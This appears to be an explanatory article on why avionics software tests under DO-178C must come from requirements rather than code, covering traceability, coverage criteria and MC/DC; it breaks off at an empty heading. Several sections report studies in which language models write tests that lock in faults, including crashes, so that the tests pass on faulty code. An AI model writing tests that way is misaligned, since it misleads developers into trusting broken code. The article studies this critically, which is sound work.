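# Requirements-based verification: why avionics tests may not be derived from the code, and what the rule would be for AI-written specifications, code and proofs

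## What does the avionics rule say?

Requirements-based verification means checking a program against a statement of what it should do. Testers take the inputs and correct outputs from that statement, not from the code. Civil aviation has worked this way since the 1990s. Under its software guidance, DO-178C, tests written by reading the code earn no credit. The question of where checks may come from now arises outside aviation too, because one AI system can write a specification, the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.

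### The document and its standing

RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, issued DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still lists the 2011 edition as current. RTCA sells the text, so public accounts of its wording mostly come from regulators, NASA and consultants.

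The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C, which is not law, as one way to show that airborne software meets the regulations. Under the FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), applicants may propose another way, but those who choose DO-178C must follow it in every applicable respect. The European regulator, EASA, has the same policy in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which adds that an alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval.

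In DO-178C, objectives matter more than activities. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA project for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) worked out the argument that DO-178C leaves mostly implicit. They point out that the activities are suggestions, so an applicant may replace them if the certification authority agrees, but not the objectives.

### From system requirement to object code

A small invented function can show how the pieces fit. An aircraft should warn its crew when it comes close to the ground with the landing gear up. That is a system requirement, and part of it falls to software. The *high-level requirements* then state what the software must do. George Romanski, the head of the verification company Verocel, described them to Wong, in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundaries with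 the system, which need not reflect how the code is organised. For the gear warning, two will do:

- **H1.** With a valid height reading, the warning is on when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and the gear is not locked down. Otherwise it is off.
- **H2.** With an invalid height reading, the warning is on exactly when the gear is not locked down.

Under H2, a height sensor failure in cruise causes a false alarm. Somebody has judged that better than missing an alarm near the ground, and such a judgement should be recorded in a requirement.

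*Low-level requirements* are detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them directly. One is enough here: set `warning` to true exactly when `gear_locked` is false and either `height_ft` is below 500 or `height_valid` is false. The programmer turns that into source code, which a compiler and linker turn into the executable object code that runs on the aircraft.

One requirement can lead to quite different programs. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a requirement to double an input `y`. A programmer can write `2 * y`, `y + y` or `y / 0.5`, and someone testing against the requirement does not necessarily know which.

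Some behaviour first appears in the lower-level requirements. Suppose the designers average the last four height readings so that the warning does not flicker. Neither H1 nor H2 asks for an average. A requirement that specifies behaviour beyond what the level above it asks for is a *derived requirement*. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a consultant's account of the changes between the two editions, the older definition depended mainly on whether a requirement traced upwards, while the new one depends on its content, so even a traceable requirement can be derived. Developers must record why each derived requirement exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Those people need to know about the average, for example, because in a fast descent it lags behind the true height and delays the warning, which they could not learn from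 H1 alone.

Derived requirements also matter for testing. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that writing any non-trivial program nearly always creates structure that the top-level specification does not determine. In DO-178B, derived requirements gave the tester something to test that structure against. If the designers never write the average down as a requirement, testers probably won't test it.

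The whole chain depends on the top-level requirements. Software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* states the assumption that a separate safety process has already put everything safety needs into the requirements. Under that assumption, software that meets its requirements is safe enough. If 500 feet is the wrong height, work under DO-178C will not correct it.

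That same safety process assigns each piece of software a level, according to the worst that could follow if the software misbehaved.

| Level | Worst effect of a software fault | Requirements that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | High-level and low-level |
| B | Hazardous: for example, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | High-level and low-level |
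| C | Major: for example, a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | High-level and low-level |
| D | Minor: for example, a slight loss of safety margin | High-level |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Level E software has no objectives to meet. At Level D, Holloway and Graydon found that the main argument needs only two steps: that the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements and source code are examined from Level C upwards.

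### What counts as a test

The avionics rule is that every test case must come from a requirement, whether it tests the software in normal operation or with abnormal inputs. The rule applies to tests of the software on its target hardware, of several components together, and of a single small unit.

A *test case*, in the DO-178C glossary, has inputs, the conditions under which the test runs, and expected results. The *expected result* is what the program should output for the given input, and under the rule the tester works it out from the requirement. For the gear warning, a first set might look like this:

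| Test | Height reading | Gear locked down? | Expected warning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 400 ft, valid | No | On | H1 |
| T2 | 400 ft, valid | Yes | Off | H1 |
| T3 | 499 ft, valid | No | On | H1 |
| T4 | 500 ft, valid | No | Off | H1 |
| T5 | Invalid | No | On | H2 |

A tester can fill in this table without seeing the code. Hayhurst and colleagues list this as one advantage of the method, because a team can develop its tests alongside the requirements. H1 reads "less than 500 feet", so a tester who knew only that sentence would choose T3 and T4, which are on either side of the boundary. T5 is a *robustness test*, which checks the response to an abnormal input.

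The last column is part of *traceability*, the recorded links between requirements, code, tests and results. Pothon explains that a reviewer uses the links from requirements to test cases to check that every requirement has its tests, the links from test cases to test procedures (the step-by-step instructions for running them) to check that the procedures carry out every case, and the links from procedures to results to confirm that every procedure was run. DO-178C also requires the links to work in both directions, so a reviewer can trace down from the requirements to find any that have no test, and up from the tests to find any that have no requirement.

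### How the wording changed

Aviation did not always have this rule. The first DO-178 dates from 1982 according to Holloway and Graydon (RTCA's own page gives 1981), and revision A followed in 1985. Revision A required *structural testing*, which means reading the code and writing tests to exercise its parts. A later discussion paper, quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, criticized revision A for defining neither what kind of structural testing would suffice nor how much each level needed. DO-178B, a complete rewrite from December 1992, dropped structural testing without mentioning it and based its testing on requirements.

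Hayhurst and colleagues partly blame the language of revision A for the persistence of old habits. But DO-178B also had loose wording. A note to its paragraph 6.4.2.1.d, on testing requirements in the form of logic equations, linked the number of test cases to the software level and to the structural coverage criterion, which sets how much of the code the tests must exercise. Pothon regards the second link as more dangerous, because a tester who lets the coverage criterion set the number of tests is close to designing them from the code. The committee behind DO-178C removed the note and reworked it as a frequently asked question (FAQ #78) in DO-248C, a companion volume of clarifications.

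DO-178B was also unclear about robustness tests. Some readers thought these were additional to the requirements-based tests, which left open what they should be derived from. DO-178C adds a note saying that robustness tests are requirements-based too. Without H2, then, a tester who wanted to feed the gear warning an invalid reading would have no expected result to compare with, and somebody would first have to decide what the software should do. Defensive programming does not remove the need for that decision, because good coding practice is no substitute for a requirement on the correct response to abnormal inputs (DO-248C, FAQ #32).

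The strongest change is a new paragraph, 6.4.4.1.d, under which only tests that trace to requirements count towards structural coverage. Before 2011, a team whose tests had missed part of the code could read the rule as accepting any test that reached that part, but the new paragraph made that reading hard to defend.

These changes do not carry equal weight. Pothon explains that the committee distinguished guidance, meaning its actual recommendations, from supporting information, which only helps the reader understand them. The notes in DO-178C and all of DO-248C are supporting information, so the robustness note and FAQ #78 explain the rule without adding to it, while 6.4.4.1.d is guidance. The committee did not want to make certification harder (its motto was "without raising the bar"), and Pothon classifies all three changes as clarifications of unclear descriptions.

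The plainest statement of the rule is also in the supporting material, in FAQ #44 of DO-248C, which was carried over from an earlier edition. The FAQ explains why structural testing is not a requirement by distinguishing it from structural coverage analysis. *Structural coverage analysis* finds the code that the requirements-based tests did not exercise. Structural testing runs the software on scenarios written from the source code. According to the FAQ, this does not meet the objective, which is for *requirements-based* tests to exercise the code. If the analysis finds a gap that calls for another test, that test must also come from a high-level, low-level or derived requirement. The FAQ is not binding, but it relies on an objective that anyone who certifies under DO-178C must meet.

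The revision left an awkward phrase in the glossary of DO-178C, which gives two examples of what a test case might be for: to verify compliance with a requirement, or to "exercise a particular program path". Taken at face value, the second example allows structural testing. After industry raised the point, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, replied with *Test Case Definition* (2022), also known as FTP1042. In the forum's opinion, developers at every level from A to D should write test cases to assure that specific requirements are correctly implemented and robustly verified. *Test Case Definition* argues from Level D, where developers must define test cases against the high-level requirements even though nobody has to measure structural coverage, so a test case cannot be, by its nature, something built from the structure of the code.

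That argument shows that developers can write test cases without using code structure, which is enough to answer the objection based on the glossary. It does not show that a developer at Level A, B or C, who has to account for unexercised code, is forbidden to write a test from the code to reach it. For those levels, the prohibition rests on 6.4.4.1.d together with FAQ #44, and the forum itself refers readers to the FAQ. The forum also cannot amend anything. Every page of its paper carries a notice that it is information and not guidance, and the phrase will stay in the glossary at least until a future working group takes the paper into account.

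### Where a test comes from and who writes it

The rule is separate from *independence*, which DO-178C also requires for some objectives. Independence means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it, or that a tool does an equivalent job. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a vendor of verification tools, summarises the DO-248C discussion paper on independence. The purpose is to keep a single misinterpretation from getting into both the design and its verification. A different person is enough for that, even one in the same company and reporting line.

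Verification objectives require independence only at Levels A and B. Holloway and Graydon list ten that require it at Level B, besides those on test coverage, and more at Level A. At Levels C and D, the tests must still come from requirements, but one engineer could write the low-level requirement for the gear warning, then the code, then T1 to T5, and comply. Even at Level A, according to LDRA's summary, the programmer may write the tests against high-level requirements such as H1 and H2, because those requirements are more of a group effort. Someone else must write the tests against low-level requirements.

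A verifier can also be independent of the developer and still break the rule. A second engineer who had no part in writing the code could open the source file, pick inputs that reach each branch, and record whatever the branch produces as the expected result. A tool that generates tests from source code does the same thing faster. In both cases the verifier is separate from the developer, but the tests are structural and fail the rule.

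The two conditions guard against different mistakes. Suppose the programmer reads "above the ground" in H1 as altitude above sea level, and writes both the code and the tests on that reading. Every test traces to H1 and passes, but the warning will stay silent during a gear-up landing at an airfield 2,000 feet above sea level. A second person writing the tests from H1 might have read it correctly. A second engineer working from the source file would have had no chance to catch the mistake, because the phrase "above the ground" is in H1 and may not appear in the code.

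### The vocabulary of proof

Each test tries one input. Formal verification, which DO-178C covers in a supplement called DO-333, uses mathematical argument to cover many inputs at once. A *specification* is the formal statement that the code has to satisfy. Its main parts are *preconditions*, which a function may assume about its inputs, and *postconditions*, which it must guarantee about its outputs. The gear warning might have the precondition that a valid `height_ft` lies between 0 and 2,500, and the postcondition that `warning` is true exactly when `gear_locked` is false and either `height_ft` is below 500 or `height_valid` is false. A proof then shows that the output meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition, not only for the five inputs in T1 to T5. In a *machine-checked proof*, a program called a proof checker has checked that each step follows. The checker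 does not check whether the specification itself is right. The postcondition has the same role in a proof as the expected result has in a test, and someone has to write it, either from H1 and H2 or from the code.

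## Why can a test taken from the code not show that the code is right?

### The argument

A test passes if the program's output for some input matches the output that the tester expected. The source of the expected output is called the *test oracle*, and it might be a requirement, a table of known answers or an experienced engineer. When a tester takes the expected output from the code, the oracle is the program under test.

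A requirements-based test passes if f(x) = r(x), where f(x) is the program's output on an input x and r(x) is the output the requirement calls for. If the program departs from the requirement on that input, the test fails. But if a tester runs the program and records its output as the expected result, the test only checks that f(x) = f(x). A program that always gives the same output for the same input will pass, even if that output is wrong.

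A pass is therefore no evidence that the code is right, because a faulty program is as certain to pass a test taken from its own code as a correct one. Someone who thought beforehand that the code had a 70% chance of being right should still think so afterwards. Hayhurst and colleagues describe verification as examining the relationship between the software and its requirements, but a test taken from the code involves only the software.

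A tester who works out the expected result by hand from the source code may find that the executable gives a different one. That is useful evidence of a compiler error or a mistake by the tester, but it doesn't show whether the code meets H1. The tester might also find a fault by reading the code rather than by running the test. But to see that a line looks wrong, they need some idea of what it should do, so they are already comparing the code with a requirement, even if it is only in their head.

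### One wrong operator

Take the gear warning with valid height readings only, so that H1 is the whole requirement: warn when the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. Suppose the programmer types `or` where H1 says "and":

`warning = (height_ft < 500) or (not gear_locked)`

An engineer writes three tests from this line, choosing inputs that exercise both conditions and recording what the program outputs.

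| Test | Height reading | Gear locked down? | Expected warning, copied from the code | What H1 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 400 ft | Yes | On | Off | Pass |
| C2 | 2,000 ft | Yes | Off | Off | Pass |
| C3 | 2,000 ft | No | On | Off | Pass |

All three tests pass, though two of the three expected results are wrong. The tests even achieve full MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which Level A software must have. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Here, C1 and C2 differ only in the height, C2 and C3 differ only in the gear, and the warning changes each time. Yet in flight, the warning would sound throughout the cruise, when the gear is up, and on every normal landing.

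Now run three of the tests from the earlier table, whose expected results came from H1.

| Test | Height reading | Gear locked down? | Expected warning, from H1 | Output of the faulty code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 400 ft | No | On | On | Pass |
| T2 | 400 ft | Yes | Off | On | Fail |
| T4 | 500 ft | No | Off | On | Fail |

Two of them fail, so the programmer has something to fix. C1 and T2 have the same inputs and differ only in the expected result, so the expected result determines whether the test catches the fault.

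### Inputs chosen from the code

*Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, a survey by Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), divides a unit test into a *prefix*, which sets up the inputs and runs the code, and an oracle. The argument applies only to the oracle. If the engineer keeps the inputs of C1 to C3 but looks up the expected results in H1, all three expected results become "off", and C1 and C3 fail, as they should. But FAQ #44 rules out scenarios written from the source code, including their inputs, and that needs a separate reason.

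Tests taken from the code are unlikely to reveal what the code lacks. In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) draw the requirements and the program as two overlapping shapes. The overlap is required functionality that the program implements, correctly or incorrectly. The rest of the requirements shape is functionality that the program lacks, and the rest of the program shape is functionality that no requirement mentions. They explain that checking tests against the requirements will generally reveal missing functionality, while analysing which parts of the code the tests exercised generally will not.

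If the programmer forgets to implement H2, the code has no branch for an invalid height reading, and an engineer who picks inputs to reach each branch has no reason to try one. T5 includes an invalid reading because H2 covers that case.

A different problem arises when the code does something that no requirement mentions. Suppose the programmer adds a button that silences the warning for a minute. An engineer working from the code would press the button and then need an expected result. No requirement gives one, so the easiest place to get it is the code, and the test again checks only that f(x) = f(x). Under the avionics rule, the engineer has to ask whether the button should be there at all.

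Engineers can still look at the code for *additional* inputs. If an engineer has tested every requirement and then finds a special case in the code at 100 feet, it makes sense to test 100 feet too. But the expected result must still come from H1, and inputs from the code cannot replace inputs from the requirements.

### Crashes and later changes

Tests written from code can catch crashes and hangs. If an input makes the program divide by zero or run forever, a tester can see that something is wrong without consulting H1. But the expected result, that the program does not crash or hang, doesn't come from the code. It is a requirement so general that people rarely write it down. It also doesn't help with a program that runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer, as the faulty gear warning does.

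Such tests also catch later changes. A developer records what the program does today, and a test fails if a later version does something else. This is *regression testing*, and it works well when the recorded behaviour is right. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) gives an example using 29 known bugs in Python projects. A language model that was given each bug's description and fix wrote tests that caught 20 of them, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favours the model because its tests targeted a known bug, while the human-written tests were general. More importantly, the model had been told what the bug was, so its expected results could draw on what somebody had already established about the correct behaviour.

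A recorded output can show that the program has changed, but not which version is right. When a developer corrects the `or` in the gear warning to `and`, C1 and C3 fail, which makes the right change look like a mistake. A test that passes on faulty code and fails once the fault is corrected is called a *fault-enforcing test*.

### How often do generated tests enforce a fault?

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a language model writes fault-enforcing tests. They took 145 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers had accepted) from three large Python projects: 50 from SciPy (scientific computing), 50 from Qiskit (quantum computing) and 45 from pandas (data analysis). They treated the merged code as correct and made faulty copies of it, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate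 change, such as a different comparison operator or constant.

They made 60,780 mutants and discarded most of them, keeping a mutant only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model, given eight attempts, could write a test that caught it. The remaining faults could therefore plausibly slip into the project, and a good test could find them.

For each pull request, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had to write a test that covered the changed lines, and it had six turns to get the test to pass. The researchers then ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible outcomes.

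| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one test enforced an injected fault. The exact rates are uncertain because pull requests varied widely (the 95% interval for SciPy runs from 8.4% to 26.2%), but in every project the entire range for fault-enforcing tests is above the range for fault-revealing ones.

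The fault-enforcing tests weaken the concession about crashes, because between 37% and 57% of them passed only if the program raised an exception, which is how Python reports an error. In one SciPy case, the injected fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings stopped with an error, and the model wrote a test that requires that error. A person would probably have taken the crash as a sign of trouble, but a crash no longer serves as a warning once someone copies it into the test as the expected result.

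### Accepting only tests that pass

The gap between the two classes comes partly from the study's design, as Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge. Existing tools for generating regression tests accept a test only if it passes on the code they receive, and the researchers deliberately kept that criterion to study its risk. If the code is faulty, a test that passes on it can only be weak or fault-enforcing, not fault-revealing. The fault-revealing tests in the table are tests that still failed after the six turns, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The researchers leave to future work the question of how many faults the model's tests would reveal if the model were not pressed over six turns to make them pass.

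However, the model could have met the criterion every time with a weak test. Going by the published counts, 11% to 29% of the tests that passed on the faulty code enforced the fault, and no acceptance rule required a share that high.

The same counts may explain why tool makers like the criterion. Among the tests that still failed after six turns, only 11% to 14% had found the fault. The rest were invalid and failed on the correct code too. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test to the developer as a possible fault in the code. With this model, the developer would have had to look into seven to nine failing tests to find one valid one, even though every program in the experiment had a fault, and most developers would soon stop looking. A better source of expected results would help more than changing how tools handle failures, and the researchers also recommend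 taking expected results from specifications, documentation or the description of the pull request.

### What happens to these tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues studied whether ordinary development weeds out the bad tests. They followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its enforcing test through up to 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault back into each new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. A generated test came to catch the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas, because new code nearby crashed because of the fault.

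The argument predicts this, because the expected result in a fault-enforcing test is a fixed value that somebody copied once, and nothing in later development compares it with a requirement. Tests written by the projects' own developers did better, later catching the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The researchers also simulated projects that merge one fault after another, each with a test enforcing it, until as many as 24 were present at once. By the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. The projects' own tests caught 14% to 30% of the faults individually, and at most 34% to 57% counting failures that the researchers could not attribute to a single fault. They describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test, so it shows that such faults can accumulate without interfering with each other, but not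 how fast they would in practice.

All these figures come from artificial faults and one small model. Some of the mutants were so obviously wrong that no programmer would have written them, which probably inflated the share of fault-revealing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues did not try a stronger model. They think one might make matters worse, because it would follow the instruction to produce a passing test more reliably. It might also be better at recognising a fault.

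### Tests written with and without sight of the code

An experiment from earlier in 2026 did not use the acceptance criterion. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) let their models repair a test only if it would not compile. They left unchanged any test that ran and failed on the faulty code, so the procedure did not filter out tests that revealed a fault.

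Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to short Python tasks. The researchers kept one faulty solution per task, excluding any that failed more than half of the reference tests because those faults were too easy to find. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the reference solution.

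With only the task description, the models detected 25% of the faults. When they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, as happens when a developer asks a coding assistant for a function and then for its tests, they detected about 14%. Giving them both the description and the code was only 1.9 points better than giving them the code alone, and 13.2 points worse than giving them the description alone. Models that can see the code seem to base their tests mostly on it. Asking a model to reason step by step before writing its tests, or to question its own draft afterwards, did not close the gap.

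Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the expected results in the tests explain the difference, though they did not check those directly. Coverage does not explain it, because the tests covered roughly 95% to 99% of the lines in every condition except code alone, where they covered somewhat less. The number of tests does not explain it either, because the largest sets of tests did not detect the most faults. For one set of tasks, they also made the descriptions deliberately vague. Tests written from the vague descriptions alone still beat tests written from the normal descriptions plus the code by 11 to 14 points.

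A detection rate of 25% is still poor, and a likely reason is that the tests were not independent of the code. The model writing the tests had already misread the description when it wrote the faulty code, and it could easily misread it the same way again. Drawing the tests from the requirement does not help if the same misunderstanding goes into both the code and the tests, as with the programmer who takes "above the ground" to mean above sea level.

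Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and *detects* the fault if its expected result also exposes the difference. Using 6,066 faulty programs and a large pool of model-written tests, they repeatedly drew small sets of tests that reached as much coverage as the whole pool. On average these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults and detected 1% to 2%. The inputs often produced a difference in behavior that the expected results almost always missed, which fits the concession that inputs from the code can be useful but expected results from the code are not.

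They then took the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked the models to write new expected results from the task description. Detection rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but by only about 7 points on average. Even that average needs some caution, because the gain appears only for the test sets chosen to catch mutants. The figures for the sets chosen by statement or branch coverage do not change at all. Better expected results should have made some difference there too, and the paper's explanation, that the inputs had stayed the same, does not account for the lack of change.

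### An experiment where the code helped

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The study used 36 real bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, the researchers took a test known to expose it, deleted the expected result, and asked a model to write a new one. The models were StarCoder and a small version of GPT-4o, both old by now. The model received either the rest of the test alone, the test and the faulty method, or the test and the whole faulty class (the unit of Java code that contains the method). An answer counted as accurate if the completed test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code.

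| What the model received | Accurate | Compiled | Accurate among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 40.7% | 49.4% | 83% |
| Test and faulty method | 40.4% | 59.2% | 68% |
| Test and faulty class | 53.6% | 76.3% | 70% |

Seeing the whole faulty class raised accuracy by 13 points. But half of the answers written without seeing any code did not compile, often because the model had to guess the names of methods. The last column divides the first figure by the second, and shows that among answers that compiled, those written without the code were right most often. This is only suggestive, since the answers that compiled without the code may have been for easier bugs, but the code seems to have mainly helped the models write valid Java.

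The code may have helped in another way, because a source file contains more than instructions. One of the bugs was in jsoup, a library for handling web pages, where a constructor that should have made an independent copy of an object left the copy sharing data with the original. The comment directly above it described a deep (independent) copy, so a model that read the comment could work out the right expected result even though the code was wrong. Names and comments often record what a programmer meant, and a tester who uses them is working from a rough sort of requirement. The argument against copied tests applies only to expected results that come from what the code does. Bodicoat and colleagues gave their models no other description of the intended behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how using the code compares with using a proper requirement.

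### Expected results from the requirement alone

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tried the arrangement closest to the avionics rule. They took ten bugs from one Java library, compared the faulty and corrected versions, and wrote a plain-English requirement for each. They then gave five models the requirement and the method's name and form, but no code or examples, and asked them to write a small program that gives the correct output for any input. Ma and Eisty compared the models' answers with their own reading of the requirement and with the actual program's behaviour.

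Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement than with the program. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the requirement 89% of the time and with the program 86% of the time. The gap could not have been much larger, because the program matched the researchers' reading of the requirement on 96% of the test cases. The fifth model, Gemma-3n, agreed very slightly more with the program.

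Ma and Eisty call the study a pilot, and ten bugs from a single library are too few to settle anything. The requirements were also unusually good for the purpose, because whoever wrote them had already seen each bug and its correction and knew which behaviour to spell out. Somebody writing H1 before the code exists would not know this. Even with these requirements, the best model was wrong on about one case in nine, and every model did badly on a rule that involved choosing a number type by counting digits.

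Tests written from requirements can also be wrong. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) reviews 26 studies of this task and names two main risks: natural language is ambiguous, and language models sometimes write fluent tests that do not match the requirement. None of the approaches met all six of the review's criteria, which include handling ambiguity, controlling invented content and tracing tests back to requirements.

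These mistakes are usually easier to find than copied ones, because they make a test fail. If a tester misreads H1 and expects the warning at exactly 500 feet, T4 will fail on correct code, and somebody will spend an afternoon finding the misreading. When the expected result comes from faulty code, the test passes, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

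## How does structural coverage analysis enforce the rule?

### Requirements first, then code

A team can take every test from a requirement and still test too little, so DO-178C has two checks on the tests, in a fixed order. In *requirements coverage analysis*, a reviewer confirms that every requirement has test cases and that these include both normal and abnormal inputs. In *structural coverage analysis*, the team then runs the same tests while a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, and has to explain every part the tests missed.

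Hayhurst and colleagues give three reasons for going beyond the requirements. The requirements may not describe everything the program does, they may be too coarse for tests to reach all of it, and tests based on them cannot confirm that the program does nothing extra. A reviewer with H1, H2 and the tests T1 to T5 can see that both requirements have tests, but anything extra the programmer has added appears in neither the requirements nor the tests.

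FAQ #43 of DO-248A, an older edition of the companion volume, explains how testing and coverage analysis work together. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the analysis shows that they reached and adequately tested all the code, the team can be more confident that there are no unintended functions. A note to the FAQ adds that code counts as "exercised" only if it has been run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. A test that runs a line without checking anything therefore does not count. Since 2011, a test that traces to no requirement does not count either (6.4.4.1.d).

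Coverage tools usually insert probes that log each part of the code as it runs. The probes change the program and can even lead the compiler to reorder two function calls. Teams therefore usually run the same tests on the original program too and compare the results.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

How thoroughly the tests must exercise the code depends on the software level. A *condition* is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, such as `height_ft < 500`. A *decision* is a whole true-or-false expression made up of one or more conditions. With H2 included, the corrected gear warning is a single decision with three conditions:

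`warning = (height_ft < 500 or not height_valid) and not gear_locked`

| Level | Criterion added at this level | What the tests must do | Enough for the gear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Statement coverage | Run every statement | T1 |
| B | Decision coverage | Give every decision both outcomes, and use every entry and exit point | T1, T2 |
| A | MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | T1, T2, T4, T5 |

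The criteria accumulate, so Level A software must meet all three. Statement coverage is very weak. The gear warning is one statement, so T1 alone gives 100% coverage, even if the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`. T1 and T2 together turn the warning on and off, which is enough for Level B. But both tests use a height of 400 feet, so a program that warned whenever the gear was not locked, whatever the height, would pass both.

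### MC/DC on two conditions

With valid height readings only, the decision shrinks to `height_ft < 500 and not gear_locked`, which has four possible combinations.

| Height below 500 ft? | Gear not locked? | Warning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | On | T1 |
| True | False | Off | T2 |
| False | True | Off | T4 |
| False | False | Off | Not needed |

T1 and T2 differ only in the gear condition, T1 and T4 differ only in the height condition, and the warning changes in both pairs. These three tests therefore achieve MC/DC. The last row is not needed, because changing either condition alone from there leaves the warning off. For an "or", the tests need the row where both conditions are false and the two rows where only one is true.

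A decision with *n* separate conditions has 2^*n* combinations, but MC/DC generally needs a minimum of only *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues work through `(A or B) and (C or D)`, which has 16 combinations. Five tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | False | True | False |
| 2 | False | True | False | False | False |
| 3 | False | True | False | True | True |
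| 4 | False | True | True | False | True |
| 5 | True | False | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 5 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, tests 2 and 4 only in C, and tests 2 and 3 only in D, and the outcome differs within each pair.

The number of tests MC/DC saves grows quickly with the number of conditions. For 36 conditions, trying every combination at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the Level A software of five avionics units from 1995. Two of the expressions had 36 or more conditions. About four-fifths had only one, and for these MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage.

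MC/DC also treats `height_ft < 500` as only true or false, so tests at 400 and 2,000 feet would satisfy it even if the programmer had typed 1,500 instead of 500. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of an output that should come on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 achieve MC/DC, but only tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 confirm that the output comes on at the right altitude. T3 and T4 check this for the gear warning, but no coverage criterion requires T3.

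MC/DC can help with a test such as T5, which has an invalid height reading and the gear not locked. The test table does not give a number for the reading, but the variable `height_ft` must still hold one. If it holds 2,000, the height condition is false, and only the invalid reading can turn the warning on. If it holds 0, the height condition is true, and the warning comes on even in a program whose author forgot H2. T5 would then pass without testing H2. Statement and decision coverage would not show this, but MC/DC would, because no test would have shown that `height_valid` can change the outcome. The team would go back to H2 and write a test with an invalid reading of 2,000 feet.

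### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

In each pair of tests so far, exactly one condition changes. This is *unique-cause* MC/DC, the original form, and it is impossible for some decisions. In `(A and B) or (A and C)`, DO-178B counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, but changing one A always changes the other.

*Masking* MC/DC allows several conditions to change at once, as long as the decision's logic shows that only one of them could have affected the outcome. Suppose one test of the gear warning has a valid reading of 400 feet with the gear not locked, and another has an invalid reading of 2,000 feet with the gear locked. All three conditions differ, and the warning goes from on to off. But the part in brackets, `height_ft < 500 or not height_valid`, is true in both tests, so only the gear can explain the change.

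In February 2001, the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities, considered a paper (reproduced by Hayhurst and colleagues) arguing that both forms of MC/DC guarantee the same minimum tests for each "and" and "or". The members present agreed that masking should be acceptable. According to Pothon, DO-178C made this official by changing the definition of MC/DC. Pothon suggests that the new wording was unclear, since the committee had to update a discussion paper to explain it.

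### What counts as a decision?

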